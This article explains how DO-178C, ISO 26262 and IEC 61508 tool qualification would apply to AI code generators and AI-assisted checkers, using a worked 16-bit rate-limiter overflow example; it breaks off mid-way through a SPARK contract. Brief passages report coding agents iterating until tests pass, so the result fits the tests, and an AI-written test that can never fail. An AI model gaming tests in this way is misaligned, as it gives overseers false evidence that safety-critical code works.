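# Can AI code generators and AI-assisted verifiers be qualified as tools for safety-critical software?

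## What tool qualification is and when a tool needs it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces or applies a car's brakes. Industry standards govern how companies develop it. DO-178C covers aircraft, ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, and IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment in general. The American body RTCA issued DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. These standards are not laws. In its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as one way of complying with the airworthiness rules but allows others. In practice, most projects follow DO-178C.

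Engineers build and check safety-critical software with compilers, code generators, test harnesses and static analysers (programs that examine code without running it). A defect in any of these tools can introduce a defect into the product or hide one. Tool qualification is the process of showing, with evidence that the applicable standard accepts, that a project can rely on a tool for a stated use without checking all of its output. Whether a large language model could ever be qualified depends first on what the project wants it to do.

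### Why the standards regulate tools

A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Occasionally it translates incorrectly without giving a warning. This error, called miscompilation, makes the product faulty even though its source code is correct.

A programmer posting online as lisper recalls a case from robotics research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the 1990s. A mobile robot occasionally crashed with its memory full of random data, but only while its arm was moving. The same system ran without trouble under a different operating system, so the team ruled out the compiler. A year later they found that the compiler had caused the crashes by producing code that released stack memory before reading a value from it. This is one person's recollection about a research robot, not a certified product, but the type of error is well documented.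 *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) describes a miscompilation in GCC, a widely used free compiler, that testing had missed for over ten years before it was discovered in March 2016.

It is less clear how much harm such errors do. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) traced known compiler bugs through real software packages. Almost half of the bugs changed the compiled program for some packages, but test suites and some manual analysis rarely found any effect on whether the software worked correctly. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace, and attributed none to a compiler, development tool, programming language or operating system. Missing code accounted for 40% of the incidents.

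That is a good record, but it comes from mature, conventional tools, mostly in projects that later tested the tools' output. It is a poor guide to how a new type of tool would perform when nobody checks its output, which is the situation the qualification rules address.

### The rule in DO-178C

DO-178C sets objectives that a project must show it has met. For example, the source code must comply with the detailed requirements and conform to a coding standard, and the tests must cover the requirements. Qualifying a tool gives the project permission, called credit, to count the tool's result towards one of these objectives.

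The central rule has two parts. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires, and when nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, lists the situations in which a project can skip qualification:

- The project does not use the tool to show compliance with any objective.
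- The tool could put an error into the software, but the project verifies the output independently of the tool.
- The tool could only miss an error, and someone independently verifies its output, including the activity that the tool was supposed to take over.

In all other cases the project must qualify the tool. The last exemption is of limited use for verification tools, which often output only "pass". The only real way to verify that result is to repeat the check, and then the tool has saved no work.

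The compiler usually goes unqualified, even though it produces every instruction that ends up in the aircraft, because the project's tests run on the compiled software and so verify the compiler's output. This works only if the tests are thorough enough. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, points out that unit tests can cover 100% of the source code by a demanding measure and still cover only 50% to 80% of the machine-level code that the compiler made from it. In his example, a single test call exercises all the compiled code for a short C loop when optimisation is off, but aggressive optimisation adds branches that the same call never reaches. Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, likewise warns that testing the compiled file alone can miss some kinds of compiler bug. Verification therefore has to be able to catch the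 errors that the particular tool is liable to make.

Verifying a tool's output also lets a project claim less credit than qualifying the tool does. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) compares the two approaches for a code generator. If the project qualifies the generator, it may be able to claim credit for some of the testing as well as for the source code, because the qualification work can include equivalent tests over a representative set of inputs. If it verifies the generated code instead, it can claim credit for only some of the source code objectives and must still do all the testing.

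### Three criteria and five levels

How demanding a tool's qualification is depends on the software level and on what an error in the tool could do. A safety assessment sets the software level according to the worst effect a failure could have: Level A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. DO-178C has three criteria for what a tool error could do.

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
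- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the project also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing some *other* process, either of verification or of development.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error, and criterion 2 does not apply.

Criterion and software level together give the tool qualification level, or TQL, from TQL-1 (most demanding) to TQL-5. Rapita Systems, a maker of verification tools, reproduces the grid:

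| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, had only "development tools" and "verification tools". DO-178C dropped both labels (FAA, *DO-178B/C Differences Tool*, 2014), but they are still convenient. A development tool meets criterion 1, and a verification tool meets criterion 2 or 3.

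Whether a verification tool falls under criterion 2 or criterion 3 depends on what the project claims credit for, not on how the tool works. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives a program that checks source code against a coding standard as a typical criterion 3 tool, provided the project claims credit only for that objective. If a project also cancels certain tests because a static analyser found nothing, the analyser falls under criterion 2. DO-178C relies on a series of verification filters, each of which may catch errors that the others miss, and the project has removed one of them because of the tool's result. Pothon gives this as the reason criterion 2 tools need a higher qualification level for software at levels A and B.

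DO-330, the companion document that sets out how to qualify a tool, has 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, by the Forum for Aeronautical Software's count. Most qualified tools are at TQL-5, where the user defines what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the project's environment, but needs no evidence of how the tool was built. At TQL-4, the project must also produce requirements that cover all the tool's functions and give some detail of its architecture, and verify the tool against them. TQL-1 takes nearly as much effort as developing Level A flight software.

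### The schemes for cars and for industry

Under ISO 26262, a project assesses a tool together with the workflow around it. In the 2018 edition, as Bagnara describes it, the project first rates tool impact (TI). The rating is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither. The project then rates tool error detection (TD), which is its confidence that other measures would prevent or catch the malfunction, as TD1 (high), TD2 (medium) or TD3 (low or unknown).

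The two ratings give the tool confidence level, or TCL. A TI1 tool is always TCL1. A TI2 tool is TCL1 if detection is TD1, TCL2 if it is TD2, and TCL3 if it is TD3. Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company, explains the TCL as how much trust the project needs to place in the tool. The name is misleading because a high TCL doesn't mean the tool has earned that trust. The project doesn't need to qualify a TCL1 tool. For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, it chooses among four qualification methods: a record of past use, an assessment of how the developer built the tool, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most critical car functions, the standard recommends the last two most strongly.

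In the car scheme, a tool that can insert an error and a tool that can miss one are both rated TI2. Whether either needs qualification therefore depends almost entirely on its TD rating, which reflects how well the rest of the workflow catches the tool's mistakes.

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, has three tool classes. T1 covers tools whose output cannot end up in the executable code. T2 covers test and verification tools that can miss an error but not create one. T3 covers tools whose output contributes to the executable code.

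### Language models, agents and conventional code generators

The typical criterion 1 tool is an automatic code generator. It takes a formal model, usually a diagram of blocks and signals in which every element has an exact meaning, and converts each element into source code by a fixed rule. This makes it possible to qualify the generator. According to Pothon, the tool's requirements define all of the translation rules, reviewers check that the rules are right, and testers check that the tool implements them. For example, one requirement might be that the tool shall generate exactly a given sequence of code for a given model element. Qualification then gives confidence that what is in the diagram is in the code, but not that the diagram itself is right.

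A large language model, by contrast, is a program with billions of numerical parameters, which its developers adjust by training it on a large body of text and code until it is good at predicting what comes next. It answers an instruction one small piece at a time, choosing each piece from the probabilities it computes from everything before it. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes a workflow in which a developer states an intention in plain language and gets source code back. The same paper notes that DO-178C requires projects to define and follow coding standards, so somebody still has to check such code against them.

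A coding agent combines a language model with software that sends the model a task, compiles and tests the code it returns, feeds back any error messages, and repeats this until the tests pass or a limit on attempts is reached. Both models and agents are learned tools, meaning their behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules.

The main difficulty for a qualification engineer is that a language model has no list of translation rules to review. Because its input is prose, there is often no exact statement of the correct output either. The output may also vary from one run to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a qualified tool be deterministic. These difficulties don't affect the three criteria, which concern what an error in the tool could do and which checks the project has given up. The criteria apply to a language model exactly as they apply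 to a compiler.

### One function, several classifications

Take a small function from a flight-control program. At every time step a new position command arrives for an actuator, the motor that moves a control surface, and the function limits how far the command may move in that one step. All the values are signed 16-bit integers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. Write *u* for the requested command, *y* for the previous output and *d* for the largest step allowed, where *d* is not negative. The next output must be:

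- *u*, if *u* lies between *y* − *d* and *y* + *d*;
- *y* + *d*, if *u* is greater than *y* + *d*;
- *y* − *d*, if *u* is less than *y* − *d*.

This takes a few lines of code, but the obvious version, which computes *u* − *y* and compares the result with *d*, can fail. Suppose *y* is −30,000, *u* is 30,000 and *d* is 100. The function should return −29,900. But the difference is 60,000, which does not fit in 16 bits, and if the code stores it in a 16-bit variable that wraps around, the stored value is −5,536. A negative difference means that the request is below the current position, so the function returns −30,100 and the actuator moves the wrong way. Tests that use only small, everyday movements would not reveal this error.

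Now suppose that the function is Level A software and that a coding agent writes it from a plain-language requirement.

In the first arrangement, the project verifies the result in full. Engineers review the code against the requirement and the coding standard, run tests that include the extreme values, and measure test coverage. The agent needs no qualification, just as a text editor needs none, and using it does not excuse the project from any verification objective.

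In the second, the team notices that the agent's last two hundred functions all passed review, and it stops reviewing the source code but keeps the tests. An objective that people used to satisfy now depends on the agent alone, so Criterion 1 applies, the level is TQL-1, and all 76 objectives apply. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives a very similar example of a TQL-1 tool, a generator that produces Level A source code from diagrams when nobody reviews the code against the diagrams. The remaining tests might well catch the overflow, and supporting material in DO-330 allows a project to argue for a lower level when other activities would probably have found the same errors. However, the certification authority has to agree, and Pothon doubted that the provision would be easier to use than the one it replaced.

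In the third arrangement a person writes the function and the same model reviews it. The model can overlook the overflow, but it cannot cause it. What follows depends on what the team does with the review, and the classification can come out in any of three ways:

| Use of the same model, at Level A | DO-178C | ISO 26262, for a comparable car function |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the function; full verification follows | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
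| Writes the function; nobody reviews the source code | Criterion 1, TQL-1 | TI2, TD2 or TD3: TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Reviews the function; an engineer repeats the review | No qualification | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
| Reviews the function in place of an engineer | Criterion 3, TQL-5 | TI2; TCL depends on the remaining checks |
| Reviews the function; the team also drops its overflow tests | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TI2, probably TD3: TCL3 |

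The ISO 26262 column requires more judgement than the other column, because a project has to argue for its TD rating and an assessor may disagree.

A tool's use can easily shift from one row to another without anyone noticing. Language models commonly attach corrected code to their review comments. If an engineer pastes that code in and nobody verifies it, the model's output becomes part of the airborne software, and the use changes from criterion 3 to criterion 1.

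The model is the same in every row, so a claim that some model "is qualified" for avionics would mean very little by itself. DO-178C ties qualification to "a specific airborne system", and the project has to declare each intended use in its certification plan. Vendors can sell a kit of evidence that reduces the work, but the user remains responsible for the result; Bagnara dismisses talk of "certified tools" as a marketing hoax. Another project can reuse a qualification without further work only if, among other conditions, the tool version and operating environment are the same and the level is no higher than before. In its guide, the FAA therefore tells its engineers to check the claimed TQL against how the project uses the tool and the level of the software.

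A tool's classification can change during its life, even if the program stays the same, when a project claims more credit for it. Pothon describes a project that qualifies a verification tool at TQL-5, records its results in service, and finds that a later verification activity never catches anything the tool missed. The project may then propose to drop that activity and use the service record to help raise the tool to TQL-4.

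## The view that AI-written code must be verified in full like any unqualified output

A project can use a language model on Level A software today without qualifying it, as long as the project verifies everything the model writes. Supporters of full verification think that safety requires nothing more. DO-178C has no procedure for qualifying programmers. However skilled the programmer is, somebody else reviews the code, and engineers run tests derived from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The case for the software rests on that evidence. A project can collect the same evidence for the same objectives when a model wrote the code, so the standard needs no new rule.

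Verifying the code in full also avoids most of the problems that make a language model hard to qualify. The model's answers may vary, but a function it has already written is fixed text, so nobody has to predict how the model would respond to other prompts. This view does rule out skipping verification. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as accepting a model's code from a plain-language request with minimal review, and concludes that the practice "offers no path to certification" under DO-178C, IEC 61508 or ISO 26262.

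### Who holds it

Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, interviewed 11 experts, each with at least five years' experience of automated driving, at two car makers. When the interviewers said that language models produce incorrect, insecure or unsafe code, all 11 replied that people's code has similar problems and suggested the kinds of testing and review the industry already uses.

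Tool makers take much the same position. Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, reports that MISRA, the consortium behind widely used C and C++ coding rules for critical systems, relaxes some advisory rules for code from conventional model-based generators but not for code from language models. MISRA holds language-model code to the same rules as human-written code, with static analysis, peer review and unit tests. Qt's *AI Productivity without Certification Risk* says that its analyser, Axivion, treats AI-generated code "identically to human-written code". Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, says reviewers should check whatever a model contributes to avionics and space software, and calls qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs".

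All three have a commercial interest in this view. Parasoft, where Rozenau works, and Qt both make static analysers, which would sell better if every line of AI-written code had to pass through one. Seres's company, Astra Labs, makes software for tracking AI-generated engineering data. The engineers at the car makers reached the same conclusion without having such a product to sell.

### The rate limiter, objective by objective

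Suppose a coding agent returns this C version of the rate limiter described earlier, where *u* is the requested command, *y* the previous output and *d* the largest step allowed:

```c
int16_t limit(int16_t u, int16_t y, int16_t d)
{
    int16_t out;
    int16_t diff = u - y;
    if (diff > d)        { out = y + d; }
    else if (diff < -d)  { out = y - d; }
    else                 { out = u; }
    return out;
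}
```

An engineer first reviews it against the requirement. The three branches match the three cases, and the algebra is right because "*u* is greater than *y* + *d*" means the same as "*u* − *y* is greater than *d*". With 16-bit variables, that holds only while the difference fits in 16 bits, so the reviewer also has to consider storage. DO-178C has a separate objective for this, the accuracy and consistency of the source code, which includes arithmetic overflow. The analysis for that objective is the first activity that should catch the defect.

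Checking code against a coding standard can miss the overflow in the rate limiter. IAR, a maker of compilers and analysis tools, warns that a simple AI-generated function may look fine until an analyser flags an implicit type conversion under MISRA C Rule 10.3, which forbids storing a value in a narrower type. The rate limiter complies with that rule. MISRA C classes the difference of two signed 16-bit values as signed 16-bit, so storing it in `diff` does not count as narrowing. An analyser that works out the range of values each variable can take would report the overflow, but a project that only checks coding rules may not run one.

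Next come the tests. The obvious ones take one example of each case in the requirement, and here they are the first three rows:

| *y* | *u* | *d* | Required output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | −500 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| −30,000 | 30,000 | 100 | −29,900 | −30,100 |

Those three tests run every statement and take both decisions each way. Level A requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Each decision here contains a single condition, so the same three tests also reach 100% on that measure. The function still drives the actuator the wrong way in the fourth row. Coverage analysis misses this error because it records which code the tests ran, and the overflow happens in that same code with different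 numbers.

Boundary-value tests, which DO-178C includes among its normal-range tests, should catch the defect, but they need some care. If the tester sets *u* or *y* to one end of its range and leaves the other at zero, only one of the four possible tests fails (*y* = −32,768, *u* = 0). It fails because the signed range has one more negative number than positive, so a tester who rounds the limits to ±32,767 gets four passes. The reliable test puts *u* and *y* at opposite ends of the range. The difference overflows for exactly a quarter of all possible pairs of *u* and *y*, and the output is then wrong whenever *d* is above zero. Ten pairs picked at random would expose the defect about 94% of the time, but tests miss it when all their values are close to everyday operation.

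Robustness tests use inputs that should never occur, such as a negative *d*. With *d* = −100 and a request equal to the current position, the function lowers the output by 100 at every step. The requirement specifies only that *d* is not negative, so the team has to decide what should happen if it is.

Traceability, which means linking every piece of code to a requirement, matters more when a model writes the code, because models add code that no requirement calls for. Öztop (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, asked six AI tools for a routine that encodes data for a serial link. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also supplied a decoder. The most serious rule violations in that task were in these unrequested decoders, where pointer arithmetic could produce an invalid address. Coverage analysis helps to find such code, since tests derived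 from the requirements are unlikely to run it. Conventional generators can also add code that no requirement calls for. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), one file of Level B code reached only 62% statement coverage, partly because the tests never ran support functions that the Simulink code generator had added.

The last item is independence, which DO-178C requires in verification for some objectives. Black Duck, another seller of analysis tools, explains this as verification by someone other than the developer. With a coding agent, it is not obvious who the developer is. An engineer who wrote the prompt, steered the agent and accepted the result has a stake in the code, so a cautious reading treats that engineer as the developer and has a colleague verify the code.

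### AI-written tests and requirements, and records of origin

If the model also wrote the requirement and the tests, they too are unqualified output that the project has to verify. Seres gives an example of a worthless AI-written test. It checks a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature, but it gets the expected answer by calling that same function, so it can never fail. A test of this kind for the rate limiter would accept −30,100 as correct. Under DO-178C, somebody has to confirm that the test procedures are correct, which here means working out −29,900 from the requirement without running the code.

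Errors are harder to catch in an AI-written requirement. Suppose the model had drafted the requirement as "compare the 16-bit difference of *u* and *y* with *d*". Code and tests could then agree with it perfectly, and a reviewer would find the error only by comparing it with the system requirement above it. That system requirement may not contain enough information to show which comparison is correct. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gave a language model a sample braking requirement, to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The model correctly answered that this needs about 3.9 *g* of deceleration, more than tyres can deliver. It drew this reasoning from its training, because the engineering record did not state where the 10 metres came from or whether anyone had verified the figure. Ji worries that another tool or prompt could produce different reasoning, and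 that engineers could not use the record to decide between them.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project that delegated the implementation and much of the review to agents. The tests and reviewing agents could give incomplete or misleading evidence, so people also had to judge what each had actually checked.

For these reasons, several authors want projects to keep provenance records. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, recommend logging the prompts, supplied context, model identity and analyser reports. Seres wants projects to trace every AI-generated item and track its review status. Ji wants the record to separate AI-assisted contributions from human ones, with explicit rules for how a person verifies and commits to them. For the rate limiter, a record might hold the model and version, the prompt with the requirement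 text, the date, the analyser report, the reviewer's name and a note of what they compared.

A record of which model wrote each function lets the project list every function a model wrote if someone later discovers that the model mishandles, for example, 16-bit subtraction. It also lets an assessor check whether the same model produced both the code and its tests. The record is not evidence that the code is correct. The need for it is in some tension with the view that full verification makes the author irrelevant.

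### What studies of AI-written safety-related code have found

Most of the measurements count violations of coding rules. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave five free chatbots the same prompt, asking for common checksum algorithms in C++ that complied fully with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and a static analyser found 13 to 67 violations in each. Together, the programs broke 20 of the 226 rules. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile.

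Those totals look worse than they are. Of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 came from a single line of test data. Umer found only one violation of a "required" rule in the checksum code itself, which ChatGPT fixed when he pointed it out.

Öztop's student report used newer tools, stricter specifications and repeated runs. Six tools each wrote two algorithms three times, producing 36 C files. The tools averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per file for a simple checksum, and between 1.0 and 15.4 for a serial-link encoder, which has to manage pointers and buffers. Claude's encoders had the fewest violations, but only one of the three worked, while ChatGPT's averaged 5.3 violations and all three worked. About half of the encoder violations were of one advisory rule, that a function should have a single exit. Rozenau notes that MISRA made this rule optional in 2025.

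Prompting can considerably reduce the number of violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* covers four models and 26 C++ tasks, with 20 runs per condition. The models started at 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. Short instructions about the rules each model broke most often cut that rate by 44% to 83%, to about four per thousand lines for GPT-5 and o3. In two of the conditions, though, significantly fewer programs passed their functional tests.

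Zinovyeva and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, give the best reason not to read too much into such scores. They compared generated code with AUMOVIO's production code on 822 functions, 574 of them in C. The engineers' C code averaged 2.45 coding-rule violations per function, and the best model's averaged 1.22. The researchers do not conclude that the model wrote safer code. The generated functions contained defensive checks nearly everywhere, such as a test that a pointer is valid, which improved their scores on the pattern-matching checker. The engineers often left out such a check because the calling code already guaranteed that the pointer was valid, but the checker could not detect this. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest violations. The researchers did not test whether any of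 the generated functions worked.

Nouri and colleagues, at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, tested how AI-written code behaves in simulated traffic. They asked GPT-4 for Python code that steers around an obstacle when braking cannot prevent a collision, then ran each version through seven scenarios, such as a car cutting in and braking, a blocked escape lane, and an empty road on which the car should stay in its lane. GPT-4 made 20 first attempts and corrected each one using the simulator's report. Two of the 40 versions passed all seven tests. Six of the 20 corrections made the code worse, producing versions that would not run in some or all of the scenarios. For adaptive cruise control, a simpler function with plenty of public code to learn from, 11 versions passed. Five open models never succeeded at the evasive manoeuvre.

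*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel and Zolfaghari, 2025) also found frequent syntax errors, invalid references and misused interfaces in automotive code from GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the success rates are out of date. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar functions may last longer, and safety-critical projects involve writing many unfamiliar functions.

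These defects, if anything, support the case for full verification, since compilers, analysers and simulators found them. But studies of this kind can count only the defects that tools found.

### Does equal verification give equal assurance?

The main objection concerns the defects that verification misses, since testing can only sample a program's possible inputs. The rate limiter has 2^47 combinations of inputs, about 140 trillion, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than four years. Engineers trust a small sample because experience has shown that the whole process, including reviews and tests, produces safe software. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. But people wrote nearly all of that software, or the diagrams from which generators produced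 it. Even MISRA's rules were "originally written for human developers", as Rozenau says on Parasoft's podcast *Testing 1-2-3*.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could matter. Suppose verification misses 1% of careless slips and 20% of misunderstood requirements. If a human team makes 90 slips and 10 misunderstandings, about three defects get through. If a model makes 20 slips and 30 misunderstandings, about six get through, even though it made half as many errors as the team.

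The evidence on the mix of defects in AI-written code is patchy. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared Python and Java functions written by people and by three models, and found that the most common types of defect in the AI code were substantially different from those in the human code. In Python, the human code had more defects in total than the code from two of the models and fewer than the code from the third. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists logic and semantic bugs among the most frequently reported, and logic bugs can come from misunderstanding what the code is for. But *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in the models' solutions to programming problems than in the human ones. This evidence comes mostly from everyday code, which is very different from Level A software.

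A stronger form of the worry doesn't depend on defect counts. Human authors do some checks that aren't recorded under any objective. AUMOVIO's engineers knew which pointers the calling code guaranteed, and a person writing the rate limiter might ask a colleague what range the commands really have. ISO 26262 requires companies to make sure their staff are competent, so under that standard the author is trusted to some extent. But a coding agent revises its code until the tests pass. Nouri and colleagues' pipeline could produce and test 40 versions in under an hour and keep the best one. A version chosen this way has passed the seven tests partly because the search selected for passing them, so the result is weaker evidence of how the code would perform in an eighth scenario.

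Supporters can answer much of this within the existing framework. Human authors have never been uniform either. Where a model's errors do differ from people's, reviewers can change what they look for. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* compares six models on four driving tasks and catalogues their most frequent faults for reviewers. The project can also prevent the agent from accessing its acceptance tests, and it can use methods that don't rely on sampling inputs. Bounded model checking translates code into logic and searches for any input that breaks a stated property, up to a limit on how many times each loop runs. The collision-avoidance project used it towards DO-178C's verifiability and accuracy objectives. The rate limiter has no loops, so the search would cover all 140 trillion combinations and find the overflow whoever wrote the code.

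That is a good answer, but it supports verifying AI-written code differently from human-written code, and probably more heavily, whereas the original claim was that it makes no difference who or what wrote the code. None of the studies above took AI-written code through a complete DO-178C verification and then counted the errors it had missed, so we are still assuming that equal verification gives equal assurance.

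### What happens to the saving

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, puts a Level A developer's output at 3 to 12 lines a day and the cost at about $100 a line. At those rates, the nine-line function above takes up to three days and costs about $900. A programmer could type it in five minutes. The rest of the money goes on requirements, reviews, tests, coverage analysis and records, which the project must still pay for if AI-written code is verified in full. If writing code makes up a tenth of a project's cost, a model that writes it for free saves at most a tenth. IAR complains that AI speeds up writing, which was never the problem, and adds pressure on verification, which was already expensive.

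Models can even increase the verification work by generating unnecessary code. If a model includes a decoder that nobody requested, engineers have to write requirements and tests for it or remove it. A needless pointer check adds a branch, which engineers have to test or justify at Level A. Zinovyeva and colleagues note that extra branches also take up memory and complicate timing analysis.

AI tools may also save some work. Code that has already been through an analyser and a simulator should reach reviewers with fewer trivial faults, and eight of the experts interviewed by Nouri and colleagues expected the team's tool to save developers time. Nine AUMOVIO developers who tried an assistant for two weeks rated their productivity gain at 4.67 on a seven-point scale. Seres claims that continuous automated checking makes up for the extra reviews, but gives no figures. These savings don't remove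 any verification objective. To reduce verification work, a project has to give a tool credit for doing some of it, and that credit is far easier to justify for a conventional checker than for the model.

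## The view that only the checker needs to be qualified

A checker examines code, or a proof about code, and decides whether the code has some stated property, such as never dividing by zero. The checker is sound if it never accepts code that lacks the property. Any function a sound checker accepts therefore has the property, whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote it. An unreliable author only causes more rejections, which take time and computing power. A project that accepts this argument can leave the model unqualified and qualify the checker instead.

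Qualifying only the checker takes much less work than qualifying the model. At Level A, a model whose code nobody verifies needs TQL-1, which has 76 objectives. A checker needs only TQL-5, which has 14, or TQL-4 if the project also relies on the checker's result to drop other verification.

### Older forms of the argument

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) considers a computer that has to run a program from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may access only certain parts of memory, and the stranger sends the program with a formal proof that it complies. The receiving computer works out from the program what has to be proved, then checks that the proof proves it. If somebody alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program complies with the policy.

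Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman applied similar reasoning to code generators in *Translation Validation* (1998). Proving that a generator always translates correctly takes a lot of work, and each change to the generator means redoing at least some of it. They proposed checking each translation afterwards instead, by proving that the C code from that run correctly implements its source program. The generator can then change freely, which is attractive for language models because they change often. But Pnueli's generator started from a program in a language with an exact meaning. If a model starts from prose, the validator has nothing exact to compare the code with, so somebody has to write a formal specification first.

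*Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes programs that return evidence along with each answer. For example, a program might test whether the points of a network can be split into two groups with no link inside either group. It returns the two groups if the split is possible, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of links, which proves that it isn't. A few lines of code can check either kind of evidence, however complicated the program that found it.

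Program proofs are also harder to find than to check. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, took six person-years and 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler itself, though a computer can easily check a finished proof. Most projects have gone without proofs because writing them takes so much work, but language models can now do much of that work. In one of the paper's examples, 48 of an agent's 59 attempts at proof steps failed before it completed the proof. Those failures do not weaken the finished proof.

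An example from mathematics came in November 2026. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a widely used proof checker, and that human experts have gone through and understood the proof. Anyone who trusts Lean can rely on the certificate without knowing how often the AI system makes mistakes. But the conjecture had already been stated, whereas a software project has to write a new statement to prove for nearly every function.

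### Who holds it

AI researchers and toolmakers have taken up the idea. Păsăreanu, Roychoudhury and Singla (2025), in *Trusted Automated Programming*, report on a meeting where 28 researchers asked whether a language model could serve as a black box whose output someone else verifies. One speaker, Yuriy Brun, called formal verification "the killer app for LLMs", because a prover guarantees the finished proof even if the model hallucinates while producing it. Philipp (2026) states the position in his title, *The Prover Is the Judge*. Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, interviews Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, who discusses machine-checked proof as a basis for trusting AI-written code.

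AdaCore published a commercial version of this view on 26 November 2026, in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*. AdaCore sells tools for Ada, a programming language common in aerospace, and for SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for formal proof. Its new product, GNAT Foundry, pairs AI code generation with SPARK proof. Under the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code", AdaCore promises that GNAT Foundry "proves every line".

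This is AdaCore's statement about its own product, and the company also offers the kits that customers use to qualify SPARK. The slogan also needs interpretation, since a prover can show that a function is free of overflow even if the function does the wrong thing. AdaCore has published a more modest trial, in which an agent translated part of OpenUxAS, a software platform for unmanned aircraft, from C++ into SPARK. The translation worked, but automatic proof went "not very far".

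### A contract for the rate limiter

To prove anything about the rate limiter, a project has to state what the function should do in a form a prover can use, usually a contract. A contract has a precondition, which the caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the function must then satisfy. The precondition here is that *d* is not negative.

An obvious postcondition, that the output differs from *y* by at most *d*, is too weak to define a rate limiter. A function that always returns *y* satisfies it, so the proof would succeed even though the actuator would never move. The postcondition also allows the wrong answer from the earlier example, since −30,100 is exactly 100 away from −30,000. A prover would still reject the faulty function, because it violates the postcondition near the ends of the range. With *y* at 32,760, *u* at −32,768 and *d* at 100, the true difference is −65,528,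 but the stored 16-bit value is 8, so the function passes the request through unchanged and the output jumps across almost the whole range in one step.

Adding that the output must move towards the request excludes the function that never moves, but still allows one that creeps along by a single unit per step. The contract has to fix the output exactly. In SPARK it could read:

```ada
function Limit (U, Y, D : Integer_16) return Integer_16 with
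  Pre => D >= 0,
  Contract_Cases =>
    (Integer (U) > Integer (Y) + Integer (D) =>
       Integer (Limit'Result) = Integer (Y) + Integer (D),
     Integer (U) < Integer (Y) - Integer (D) =>
       Integer (Limit'Result) = Integer (Y) - Integer (D),
     Integer (U) in Integer (Y) - Integer (D)
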